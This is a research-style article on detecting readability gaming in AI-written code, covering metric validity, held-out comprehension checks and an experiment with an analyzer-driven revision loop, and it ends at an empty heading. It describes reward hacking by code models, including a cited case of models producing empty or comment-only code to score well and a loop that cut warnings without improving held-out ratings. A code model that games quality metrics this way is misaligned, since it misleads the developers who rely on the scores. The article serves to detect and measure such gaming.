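# Held-out comprehension checks and rotating metrics for detecting readability gaming in AI-generated code

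## Readability metrics, comprehension and the signs of gaming

Readability gaming occurs when code scores higher on a readability metric, an automatic score meant to reflect how easy code is to read, without becoming easier for people to understand. It can happen wherever developers use such a metric to steer an AI model or agent that writes code. They may train the model on the score, generate several outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, or return the score to an agent and ask for another attempt. Each method pushes the code toward whatever raises the score. That may well be clearer code, but some edits raise the score without helping readers, and a model or agent can arrive at them without any intention to cheat.

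Take a short Python function that works out a shipping charge:

```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    if order.country == "US":
        if order.weight > 20:
            return 15
        if order.total >= 50:
            return 0
        return 5
    return 30
```

A generator under pressure to lower the function's complexity might produce this instead:

```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    if order.country == "US":
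        return process(order)
    return 30

def process(order):
    if order.weight > 20:
        return 15
    return handle(order)

def handle(order):
    if order.total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Both versions return the same charge for every order, but two common metrics favor the rewrite. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of linearly independent paths through a function, which for code like this equals the number of conditions plus one. The original scores 4, and each function in the rewrite scores 2. Cognitive complexity, which the software company SonarSource introduced in 2017, adds a point for each break in straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, and a further point for each level of nesting around it. The original scores 5 and no function in the rewrite scores more than 1. A tool that reports the average or the worst function would record a large improvement.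 A reader would see little of it, because the names "process" and "handle" carry no information and the rule for domestic orders now sits in three places. (Total cyclomatic complexity has actually gone up, from 4 to 6.)

Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity can rank the same code differently. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) compares a loop that contains a condition to a three-way switch statement. Cyclomatic complexity ranks the switch as worse, with 3 branches to the loop's 2, while cognitive complexity ranks the loop as worse, 3 to 1.

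Another common metric is the linter count, the number of warnings that a style-checking program, or linter, issues for a piece of code. Another is the rating from an AI judge, a language model that reads the code and usually gives a written reason for its rating.

Splitting a function is sometimes the right choice. In *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 novices as they worked out the output of eight small programs. Each novice saw four programs with the logic in one block and four with it moved into a separate, descriptively named method. For a factorial program, the split cut the median time spent on the affected lines from 62.2 to 13.1 seconds. It raised the median from 8.8 to 21.6 seconds for a program that sums numbers, and from 2.5 to 6.9 seconds for one that computes the area of a square. Over all eight programs, the difference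 was not significant. These were beginners reading toy programs, and professionals may well behave differently, but a fixed preference for splitting would have helped these readers on some programs and slowed them on others.

### Perceived readability, time and correctness

Experiments on code comprehension measure at least three outcomes. Perceived readability is a reader's judgment of how clear the code is. Time to understand is how long the reader takes to answer a question or finish a task. Correctness of understanding is whether the answer is right. A comprehension check is a task with a known right answer that a person can complete only by understanding the code. It measures correctness and usually time.

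Ordinary code can seem readable and still be incorrect. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of four lines that fetch a web cookie and attach it to a request. The lines are short and the names are good, but a developer who does not know the library cannot tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might fail or return nothing.

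In their experiment, 63 participants, most of them students, each read up to eight of 50 methods from open-source Java systems and said after each one whether they had understood it. Those who said yes then answered three questions without seeing the code, about the meaning of a name, the purpose of an internal call and the purpose of an external component. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) tabulate 440 of these readings in *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*. Participants claimed to understand the code in 69.1% of them and answered at least two questions correctly in 48.9%. In the other 20.2%, they claimed to understand but answered fewer than two correctly, so roughly three in ten claims of understanding were wrong.

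Seeing a metric's score can also change how difficult people think code is. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2021) showed two groups of students the same three Java methods with an invented difficulty score beside each. One group saw 4 out of 10 for every method and the other saw 8. The first group's difficulty ratings for the three methods totaled 15.4 out of 30 on average, and the second group's totaled 20.8, a large effect. A combined measure of speed and correctness averaged 0.37 in both groups. With 43 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on performance, but the effect on ratings is hard to dismiss. Anyone who collects human ratings to check a readability metric should therefore hide the metric's value from the raters.

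### How well metrics track understanding before optimization

Scalabrino and colleagues used the same readings to test 121 candidate metrics. Most described the code itself, and the rest described its documentation or the developer's experience. Removing near-duplicates left 73 metrics, of which 51 showed no correlation with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlation with correctness had a magnitude of about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank. That correlation was with a measure of textual coherence, and it was in the wrong direction, since more coherent code went with slightly worse answers.

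Combining metrics helps a little. Scalabrino and colleagues discuss a reanalysis of the experiment's first 324 readings, in which a combined model could partly distinguish code that readers understood from code they didn't. Their own combined models, built on the full data, could also do this to some extent, but the best still misclassified 33% of readings.

Part of the problem is that readers differ so much. In the same data, correctness varied slightly more between people reading one method than between methods read by one person. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment that had found a link between code metrics and the time three similarly skilled Master's students needed to fix bugs. The replication gave the same code to seven undergraduates with more varied skills and did not find the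 link. Where several of them fixed the same bug, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest. These differences between readers may explain why the link disappeared. Ten people across two experiments are too few to settle this, but the explanation fits the larger study.

Cognitive complexity has better support, at least for some outcomes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled ten experiments with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 code snippets. If the metric works, people should take longer on snippets with higher complexity, give them lower ratings and answer fewer questions about them correctly.

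| Outcome | Experiments | Snippets | Average correlation with cognitive complexity | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to understand | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Perceived understandability | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

The result for correctness is weak and inconsistent. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensate for difficult code by spending longer on it, so the difficulty affects how long they take rather than how well they answer. The correlation with time is not directly comparable with those in the 121-metric experiment, which look far weaker, because the meta-analysis averaged all readers of a snippet before computing correlations. This averaging removes most of the differences between people. The metric also seems to be little improvement on older ones. Lavazza, Abualkishik and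 Liu reused measurements from several earlier experiments and found that it correlates with understandability about as well as traditional measures do and adds very little to a predictive model.

Researchers still use these counts as stand-ins for comprehension, sometimes with suitable caution. *Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers* (2026) uses both complexity metrics, acknowledges that they "do not directly capture human cognitive processes", and adds a test with human readers.

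The main evidence on AI judges comes from CoReEval, a benchmark presented in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025). Ten language models rated 656 code snippets that people had already rated. The correlation between model and human ratings was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. An older statistical model built on features of the code's text and structure did slightly better on Java, at 0.31. Comments, naming, indentation and structure made up more than 82% of the aspects mentioned in the AI judges' written reasons, while clarity made up about 8%. Comments and indentation are among the easiest things for a generator to change without changing the code's logic.

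Those models date from about 2024, and newer ones still have the problem. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, repeated the exercise on 124 of the Java snippets, each rated by nine students. On their agreement scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19 against the students' median rating. A student held out from the panel scored 0.40 against the other eight. Two methods that combine ratings from several model calls scored 0.46 and 0.52, statistically level with the held-out student. This is encouraging for panels of judges, but the target is perceived readability, so a judge that matched the students perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes about what they had understood.

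### The divergence test

These correlations come from code that nobody had tuned to the metrics. Once a metric becomes a training signal, the generator moves toward high-scoring code of kinds that may have been rare in the original samples, so the old correlation may no longer hold. Detecting gaming therefore requires a held-out measure, a second measure of the same quality that developers use only for checking. The sign of gaming is that the optimized score rises over successive rounds while the held-out measure stays flat or falls.

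The test uses changes in scores, so a constant bias in either measure cancels out. Suppose a judge's score equals the true readability Q plus a fixed amount b. The change between two rounds is then (Q₂ + b) − (Q₁ + b) = Q₂ − Q₁. In CoReEval, AI judges rated 65% of snippets as readable and human raters only 44%, but a judge that scores 21 points too high in every round will not produce a rising score on its own. A constant bias from unusually strict reviewers cancels in the same way.

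But the bias has to be constant, and it often varies with the kind of code. On Java, CoReEval's judges rated 66.7% of ordinary functions and 53.9% of unit tests as readable, while human raters found tests slightly more readable than functions (46.1% against 43.3%). If the first round sampled tests and the next sampled ordinary functions, the judges' score would rise by almost 13 points while the human score fell by about 3. This would look like gaming even if the generator had not changed. Using the same programming tasks in every round removes this particular false alarm.

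Noise can also produce a divergence. Suppose half of all comprehension answers are correct, close to the rate in Scalabrino and colleagues' data, and a team collects 100 independent answers per round. The difference between two rounds then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A real improvement of 5 points would show up as a decline roughly one time in four.

Easier tasks can look like gaming. When a generator moves on to simpler assignments, its functions get shorter and their complexity scores improve, but correctness has little room to rise if readers were already answering nearly everything correctly. In da Costa and colleagues' experiment, correctness did not differ between two versions of a program that computed the area of a square. Each novice saw only one version and needed a single attempt, although those with the split version spent almost three times as long on the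 affected lines. Easier comprehension questions can hide gaming, because they raise the held-out score regardless of any change in the code.

Finally, the held-out measure may be only weakly related to the readability metric. If two measures correlate at r on ordinary code and the relation is roughly linear, selecting code that is one standard deviation better on one should improve the other by about r standard deviations. For cognitive complexity, the pooled figures predict a gain of about 0.13 standard deviations in correctness and 0.54 in time. These estimates are probably too high, because the correlations compare different snippets, and a long function has both more branches and more to read. Correctness could therefore stay almost flat without any gaming. A flat result can be interpreted only by comparing it with the gain that the original correlation predicts, and for complexity metrics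 a team should record reading time as well as answers. A clear fall in the held-out measure on unchanged tasks is much harder to explain without gaming.

Held-out measurement can follow three protocols. In the first, people complete comprehension checks on a sample of the generated code. The second scores the code automatically, either using measures kept out of the training signal or rotating the quality criteria from one round to the next. In the third, paired review, one person compares two versions of the same code without knowing their origin or scores.

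Comparing versions in pairs has some indirect support. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, trained statistical models on human measurements of 150 Java snippets. Models that predicted a snippet's score in isolation beat naive guessing by at most 33.4% on average, and often did worse. Models that predicted which of two snippets people would find easier beat naive guessing by up to 137.8%. De Silva et al. attribute the difference to noise in the individual measurements, which matters less when only the order counts. However, their pairs were different snippets, and two versions of one function may be much closer in difficulty and so harder to rank.

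## An analyzer loop scored on measures it did not optimize

The closest direct test of held-out scoring on AI-written code is an experiment in *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026). Models revised their own programs to remove warnings from static analyzers, which inspect code without running it. Kadam scored the results by counting the remaining warnings and also with measures not used in the revisions. The experiment is part of a larger project that reviews 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and re-tests ten techniques on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 31 and 26 billion parameters.

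### How the loop works

The loop starts from the model's first attempt at a task. Three analyzers check the code. Pylint is a Python linter, Bandit looks for security flaws, and Safety looks for packages with known vulnerabilities. The model receives up to three of their findings, security problems first, and writes a revision. The loop keeps the revision only if it passes the public tests (the examples in the task prompt) and has fewer findings than the version before it. A budget of four model calls allows at most three revisions.

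These rules don't require the code to become clearer. In the shipping example, after the logic has moved into "process" and "handle", the loop could add the docstring "Process the order." to "process". A docstring is the short description at the top of a Python function, and Pylint's default settings produce a warning when it is missing. The addition removes that warning without changing behavior, so the loop would keep the revision. A docstring that explained the surcharge for heavy orders would help a reader, but it would remove only the same warning.

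### Best-of-four as the baseline

Kadam compared the loop with best-of-n sampling, with n set to four. The model wrote four independent solutions, a filter removed those that failed the public tests, and a ranker chose the one with the lowest weighted count of findings from the same three analyzers. A single unrefined sample would have been a weaker baseline, because the loop gets up to four calls and a rule for choosing among the results, and almost any method with those advantages should beat one attempt. Both methods have the same maximum number of calls and use the same signal, but only the loop shows the model the findings and has it edit the code to remove them.

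The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about whether a technique helps. One of the ten techniques adds an instruction to write high-quality code. With a single call, the instruction increased maintainability issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines on all four models. With four samples and the ranker, the instructed code had fewer issues than a single plain sample on every model, but the improvement came from sampling and ranking, because best-of-four without the instruction had fewer still. On Opus 5.5, the counts were 21.4 for a single plain sample, 20.0 for best-of-four with the instruction and 15.3 for best-of-four without it.

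The same thing happened when Kadam ran 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. By point estimate, 51 of them scored better than a single sample on what they were meant to improve. Only one, no more than chance would produce, beat best-of-n on its main measure by more than the 95% margin of error, and 22 did worse.

Best-of-n is still not a neutral baseline, because its ranker also favors code with few findings. The comparison is therefore between weaker and stronger optimization of the same signal. As the number of samples grew, best-of-n kept lowering the issue count, but on both Gemma models its code passed fewer of the hidden tests in HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. The budgets were also not exactly equal in practice, because the loop and two other iterative techniques often stopped early. They used about 60% of their allowed calls on average, which may have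 limited the loop's results.

### What changed and what did not

The main readability results come from several hundred tasks in two existing benchmarks. The prompt for every technique, including the single sample, contained the benchmark's own quality requirement. The issue counts come from SonarQube, a commercial analyzer that imports the reports of the loop's three analyzers and adds its own checks, so the counts overlap heavily with the issues the loop was designed to reduce. The AI judge is Claude Opus 5.5, with a control for code length.

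| Model | Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | AI judge (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Single sample | 21.4 | 7.68 | 4.30 |
| | Best-of-four | 15.3 | 7.26 | 4.73 |
| | Analyzer loop | 7.8 | 7.75 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Single sample | 29.2 | 10.72 | 3.55 |
| | Best-of-four | 21.8 | 10.40 | 3.92 |
| | Analyzer loop | 11.3 | 9.79 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Single sample | 26.5 | 9.83 | 3.74 |
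| | Best-of-four | 19.2 | 8.86 | 4.48 |
| | Analyzer loop | 10.2 | 9.01 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Single sample | 28.9 | 9.69 | 3.96 |
| | Best-of-four | 20.7 | 9.91 | 4.27 |
| | Analyzer loop | 10.8 | 9.44 | 3.84 |

The loop leaves 7.8 to 11.3 issues per thousand lines by the analyzer's own count, about half as many as best-of-four, and Kadam found a similar gap on nine other models. On a separate set of 470 Python tasks, about 38% of the loop's programs had at least one maintainability issue, compared with 72% to 75% for best-of-four.

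The loop had no consistent advantage on the other measures. Compared with best-of-four, its code was more complex on Opus 5.5 and less complex on gpt-oss-120b, and the differences on the Gemma models were within the margin of error. The judge rated the loop's code lower on all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points, and each difference exceeded its margin of error. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the loop clearly lower ratings on three models and never clearly higher ones.

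Human ratings are less decisive. Kadam and a second engineer rated a sample of the outputs without knowing the model, the technique or any automated score. Every technique came within 0.19 points of best-of-four on the five-point scale. The loop scored 0.14 points below it, with a margin of about 0.26, so plausible values run from 0.40 points worse to 0.12 points better. That range includes both zero and the AI judge's average deficit of about 0.34. The ratings therefore can't establish that people found the loop's code worse, though they make a large improvement over best-of-four unlikely.

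Compared with a single sample, the loop raised the judge's score by 0.20 to 0.23 points on three models and lowered it by 0.12 on the smaller Gemma model, so it did not simply damage the code. The extra reduction in issues beyond best-of-four is suspicious because, on every model, the loop removed more than twice as many issues per thousand lines but produced at most about half of the gain in the judge's score. A team that compared the loop only with a single sample would have seen issues fall by more than 60% and the judge's score usually rise a little, and would have had no reason to suspect gaming.

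The security results are similar, and the held-out measure is stronger because it uses tests and working attacks. Analyzers flagged security issues in 14% to 16% of the loop's programs, compared with 31% to 38% for best-of-four. But the loop and best-of-four did not clearly differ for any model on two benchmarks that check whether programs both work and withstand attack. The loop beat a single sample on one of these benchmarks for both Gemma models, so it again made some real progress, though less than the analyzer results suggested.

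### Why a strong correlation did not carry over

The loop cut the analyzer's issue count to about half the level of best-of-four, but Kadam's own ratings did not improve. That seems hard to reconcile with the correlation of −0.81 between ratings and issue count across 440 outputs, which means that code with fewer issues usually received much better ratings. Researchers would normally take a correlation that strong as good evidence for a metric.

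The most likely explanation is that fewer issues and better ratings have a common cause. A stronger model tends to choose better names, organize the code better and trigger fewer warnings. Across the thirteen models in the wider study, those that solved more contest problems had fewer issues (a correlation of −0.96) and higher judge scores (0.90). Among single samples, Opus 5.5's code had about eight fewer issues per thousand lines than gpt-oss-120b's, and the judge rated it 0.75 points higher. When the loop was run on Opus 5.5, its code had 7.5 fewer issues per thousand lines than best-of-four's, almost the same difference, but the judge rated it 0.20 points lower. Editing a program to remove its warnings lowers the count but does not necessarily improve the program's names, organization or other qualities.

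This would also explain why best-of-four did better with the judge. It chooses among complete drafts, and a draft with few warnings is probably better in other ways too, whereas the loop can lower the warning count directly. Kadam did not test this explanation. If it is right, selection would presumably run into the same problem once it became strong enough.

The correlation may also be inflated because it uses the total number of issues, and longer programs can contain more issues. It also relies only on Kadam's ratings, which matched the second engineer's ratings less closely (0.66) than they matched the analyzer's count. This suggests that Kadam's ratings and the count reflect some of the same features. The human sample is also small once it is divided among the techniques, so the ratings could have missed a modest improvement. But the judges scored every readability output, and their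 results do not point to an improvement either, so noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain why none was found.

Anyone choosing a metric should therefore test it on code that a generator has already optimized against it, as well as on ordinary code.

### Empty programs and the correctness gate

The loop in this experiment had to keep the code passing the public tests. Without that requirement, a quality score can reward code that does nothing. REAL, a method Yao, Wang and colleagues published in 2025, trains models with feedback from program analysis. Kadam recounts that its developers found that "optimizing for code quality alone leads to reward hacking". The model learned to produce empty code or nothing but comments. An empty program has nothing for an analyzer to flag. In another study Kadam cites, effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a formula based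 on length, complexity and the number of operators and operands.

Static checks do not always lead to this. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard programming tasks, with one type of reward at a time. A static-checking reward, which never ran the code, improved most correctness scores on three of the models, but three of five scores fell on the fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder. A reward for valid syntax alone did more harm to one model, DiffuCoder, whose success rate on the HumanEval programming benchmark dropped from 65% to 49%. Valid syntax is a much narrower requirement, which a model can meet without solving the task. The evaluation covered correctness and training cost, so it can't show whether the code became easier to read.

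The usual remedy is to combine quality with correctness. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends making test results the main reward wherever the code can run. It recommends applying rewards for preferences, including readability, only to code that already works. Under that rule, an empty program gets no reward, even if an analyzer rates it as clean.

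Kadam trained both Gemma models with a reward of this kind, given only when the code passed its tests and had no analyzer findings. The trained models, also sampled four times per task, left about a third fewer issues than the best of four samples from the original models. The judge's score was level for the larger model and 0.17 points higher for the smaller one. Optimizing against an analyzer therefore doesn't always lower a held-out rating, although the gain was again small compared with the fall in issues.

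A correctness gate can't separate clear code from unclear code, since the split-up shipping function passes every test the original passes. It may not fully protect correctness either. On HumanEval+, the loop's pass rate on the hidden tests was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than a single sample's on three of the four models. Kadam offers two explanations: the models may have met these problems in training, or scores near the top may have had little room to rise. There was no clear loss on programming contests held after the models' training, but on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in real code repositories, the loop lowered Opus 5.5's success rate from 75% to 66%. The readability scores also include programs that failed their tests, so the loop could score better than it should if the programs it broke were short and simple.

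### How rare such checks are, and how far this one goes

Most research on improving AI-written code would not reveal a problem like this. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 526 measured correctness, but only 70 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve, for example by checking how a security technique affected readability. Only 17% used human evaluation. Studies could also have checked their target quality with a second instrument, but Kadam reports that few both require working code and evaluate it with an instrument separate from the feedback signal.

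The experiments cost $64,330 in model usage fees and $5,900 for fine-tuning, and involved 13.7 million requests. That covered all ten techniques, the nine additional models and the comparison of 66 published techniques, with three runs of every configuration. A team comparing one loop with best-of-four on its own tasks would need only a small part of this budget, plus time from human raters, which these figures don't include.

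The results warrant caution. Kadam is the only author and works for the company that funded the research. Kadam also supplied some of the ratings, and the other raters were colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote some of the code, judged all of it for readability, and selected and summarized studies for the review. Self-preference is unlikely to explain the loop's lower scores, because each comparison is between two sets of code from the same model and the GPT judge mostly agreed with Claude. Most of the tasks were short Python functions, so the loop might behave differently on a large codebase.

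The most important limit is that none of the held-out readability measures tested understanding. The judges and human raters gave opinions about the code but did not have to predict its output or answer questions about it. Readers in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment often misjudged their own understanding, so the loop could have made its code easier or harder to understand without the raters noticing.

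## Comprehension questions for readers of AI-written code

Comprehension questions test understanding directly, but each one measures only the kind of understanding it asks about. Wyrich (2023) observes in *Source Code Comprehension* that researchers share no definition of code comprehension and in practice treat it as whatever their tasks measure. In *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022) sorted the tasks from 95 experiments into four groups: providing information about code, giving an opinion on it, debugging it and maintaining it.

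### Four kinds of question

The shipping function charges 30 for a foreign order. For a US order, it charges 15 if the weight is more than 20, nothing if the weight is 20 or less and the total is at least 50, and 5 otherwise.

| Task | Example | Right answer | A way to get it right without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | What does the function return for a US order that weighs 25 and totals 60? | 15 | Step through the lines mechanically |
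| Summarize the purpose | When does a US order ship free? | When it weighs 20 or less and totals at least 50 | Guess from names, comments or how shops usually work |
| Locate a change | Free US shipping should start at 40. Which line has to change? | The line that compares the total with 50 | Search for "50" |
| Name what would break | If the function checked the total before the weight, which charges would change? | Heavy US orders totaling at least 50 would ship free | Reason from the wording of the question |

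Questions that ask readers to predict a program's output are the easiest to score. But Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, points out that a reader can simulate code one instruction at a time without understanding its purpose. Feitelson counts output prediction as comprehension only when readers answer after they can no longer see the code.

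Readers can also make the opposite mistake and answer from what the code is supposed to do. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 32 beginners descriptions of five functions and asked them to predict the output for three inputs. The students then did the same for AI-written code for each problem. They got all three outputs right in 59% of cases from the description but in only 32.5% from the code. Half of the programs had bugs, and 29 of the 32 students repeated their earlier prediction at least once when the code did something else. A good question therefore uses an input for which a plausible assumption gives the wrong answer. In the table's first example, a reader who assumes that large orders always ship free will answer 0.

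A question about what would break can be easy if it includes the relevant code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) showed students a snippet from their own web page and asked what would happen if one element's identifier changed. Anyone who knows how web pages work could probably have worked out the answer from the snippet.

The question also has to depend on whatever the metric caused the generator to change. Feitelson describes two experiments on indentation. In one, participants answered questions about the structure of a 102-line program, and indentation had some effect. In the other, they had to say what 17-line functions would print, and the experiment found no effect, perhaps because nobody needed the indentation to answer. The same could easily happen in a check for readability gaming. A foreign order costs 30 in both the original shipping function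 and the split-up version, and a reader can see this without looking at "process" or "handle".

### Guessing, prior knowledge and rereading

Multiple-choice questions are quick to score, but guessing shrinks the measured difference between versions of the code. Suppose there are four options and readers who don't know the answer choose at random. If 60% of readers understand one version and 40% understand the other, the expected scores are 70% and 55%, so a 20-point difference in understanding appears as 15 points.

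Implausible wrong options make this worse. Feitelson describes a question about a variable's name with the options "fill_pathname", "full_mathname", "full_pathname" and "full_pathnum", only one of which makes sense. Zi and colleagues avoided the problem by having students type their answers. Another precaution is to give the questions to people who haven't seen the code. When Balepur and colleagues did this with two students and 12 questions, the students got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the questions didn't give away their answers, although such a small trial would miss a slight giveaway.

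Readers can also answer questions from prior knowledge instead of reading the code. Someone who recognizes a textbook sorting algorithm can describe it without following the code, and someone who has worked on shipping software may guess the rules in a shipping program. Feitelson suggests taking code from general-purpose libraries, since understanding it requires little knowledge of a particular business. Balepur and colleagues measured prior skill with a 12-question quiz on web programming and found that quiz scores strongly predicted comprehension scores. A team can use such a quiz to form groups of similar ability.

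Researchers limit rereading in several ways. Scalabrino and colleagues hid the code before asking their questions, which stops readers from searching for the answer but also tests memory and may favor shorter code. Another method, which Feitelson describes, stops the clock and freezes the code when readers say they have understood it, and only then lets them answer. A third leaves the code visible but sets a tight time limit, which penalizes slow readers. For a check on gaming, it seems best to leave the code visible, set a generous limit and record how long each answer takes, because developers can normally reread code and extra difficulty may show up only in the answer times.

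### What recent experiments measured

Four recent experiments gave comprehension tasks to people who had worked with AI tools. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six Java snippets of about 30 to 70 lines and could consult Google's Gemini on three of them. Without AI help, they then answered four multiple-choice questions about each snippet, covering maintenance, purpose, execution and structure. The code stayed on screen, but the students had only 2 to 3 minutes to answer, which discouraged them from leaving the reading until the quiz.

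Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested comprehension by planting errors in code instead of asking questions about it. Their 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, wrote one short Java method themselves, produced another with an AI chat model, and read only the task description for a third. The experimenter then put four errors in each of a participant's two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, for the participant to find. Participants did not know about this test in advance.

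In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, the first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and the second with it. After each feature, the students answered eight questions about the application, including which files would need to change to add an error message and what would happen if a block of code were missing.

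The largest of the four was Balepur and colleagues' experiment, in which 54 students built a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. An AI model wrote 12 questions about each student's code, six on recalling it and six on what it did.

| Experiment | Comparison | Measured understanding | Participants' own ratings |
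|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | With AI help / without | 3.22 / 3.23 out of 4 | No significant difference in workload or difficulty |
| Oertel and colleagues | Own code / code produced with AI / unseen code | 88.5% / 80.0% / 66.9% of errors found | Top rating for understanding from 24 / 17 of 33 people; unseen code not rated |
| Qiao and colleagues | With Copilot / without | 48% / 52% of points | 10 of 15 said Copilot did not help them understand |
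| Balepur and colleagues | Agent / chatbot | Lower with the agent, by more than 0.8 standard deviations | Lower understanding with the agent |

An easy comprehension quiz can miss a difference in mental effort. White and colleagues' quiz was too easy to separate the conditions with and without AI help, since students got every question right on about half of the tasks. The students also wore a small motor that vibrated every few seconds, and they pressed a button when they felt it. Their responses were 11.2% slower with AI help, a sign of greater mental effort, and still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when the AI was no longer available.

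In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, Copilot halved the time students took on the first part of a feature and raised the average number of tests passed from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13, but comprehension did not improve. Students always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which should have helped their scores, though they may also have been tired. Fifteen students are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but the results show that passing tests is poor evidence of understanding. One student passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 out of 15 on the comprehension questions.

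In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, part of the advantage of self-written code came from memory. Participants said they found 59.3% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in the code they produced with AI. For the same reason, people who helped produce a function are poor test readers for it.

Self-ratings matched performance more closely in some of these experiments than Scalabrino and colleagues' results suggest. Balepur and colleagues found that students who reported better understanding also scored higher. In Oertel and colleagues' data, each extra point on the five-point rating was associated with about 20% less time per error found. But 18 of the 33 people gave the same rating to the code they had written and the code they had produced with AI, so the ratings would not have shown much of the difference between the two.

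These participants also knew whether they had written the code themselves, which gave them an obvious clue. Someone reading two unfamiliar functions has no such clue, and tidy formatting could easily make the harder one feel clearer. Self-ratings take little effort to collect alongside the questions, but a check for gaming shouldn't rely on them.

### Testing the reader and testing the code

Because all four experiments varied how people worked, they can show that someone understands less after delegating the writing to an agent, but not whether a readability metric made the agent's code harder or easier to read. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, for example, the two groups ended up with different code and had also played different parts in writing it, so a low score could come from either difference.

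In an exploratory analysis of the 27 students who had used the agent, Balepur and colleagues found that those whose JavaScript had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments scored higher. They suggest using readability metrics in training, with precautions against reward hacking. But they did not assign the shorter code at random, so students who gave the agent more precise instructions might have received shorter code and also understood it better. In that case, a generator that learned to delete comments would improve its metric without helping readers understand the code.

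Testing the code requires comparable readers to answer the same question about different, randomly assigned versions of the same function. Avidan and Feitelson ran a similar experiment, described by Feitelson, using six functions from real software libraries. They showed each function either with its original variable names or with the names replaced by a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, the original names did not make readers significantly faster, and all the mistakes were in versions with the original names. Some of those names were apparently so misleading that single letters worked better. The original versions would presumably have scored higher on most readability metrics.

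Zi and colleagues also tested versions of each function with and without bugs, comments, and loops or similar constructs. Students did much worse when the code had bugs, but comments and loops had no clear effect. With 160 attempts in all, the experiment could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

A team could test for gaming in the same way. Suppose it has ten functions, each in an ordinary version and a version optimized for a readability metric. Both versions come from the same generator and pass the same tests, so that bugs don't distort the comparison. The team recruits 40 developers who have never seen the code and splits them at random into two groups of 20. Group 1 reads the optimized versions of functions 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and the ordinary versions of the rest. Group 2 reads the other version of each.

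Each developer reads five optimized and five ordinary functions, but never both versions of the same function, because working out the first would give away the answer for the second. Since people tend to be slower on their first task, each developer starts with a practice function and then gets the ten functions in a different random order. Nothing on the screen identifies the version. Each function has one question, with the same wording and right answer for both versions, so it can't mention a helper such as "process" that exists in only one of them.

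Each group gives 100 answers about the odd-numbered functions and 100 about the even-numbered ones. The results might look like this:

| Functions | Group 1 | Group 2 | Optimized minus ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Optimized: 65% correct | Ordinary: 60% correct | +5 points |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Ordinary: 70% correct | Optimized: 55% correct | −15 points |
| All ten | | | −5 points |

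In this invented example, Group 1 happens to have better readers. If *g* is its advantage and *d* is the effect of optimization, the difference is *d* + *g* on the odd-numbered functions and *d* − *g* on the even-numbered ones, so the average is *d*. Here *g* is 10 points and *d* is −5. A team that tested only the odd-numbered functions would have seen a 5-point gain and concluded that optimization made the code easier to understand.

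The design removes the imbalance between the groups, but the results are still noisy. With 200 answers per version, the standard error is about 5 points, as large as the drop.

To avoid a quiz as easy as White and colleagues', the team can run a short pilot and choose questions that about half of readers get right on the ordinary versions. It should also analyze time and correctness separately, because in a combined score an effect on one could hide an effect on the other. Feitelson cites an experiment in which loops that counted down took readers slightly longer, while loops with unusual start or end points caused more mistakes.

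### Quizzes before merging

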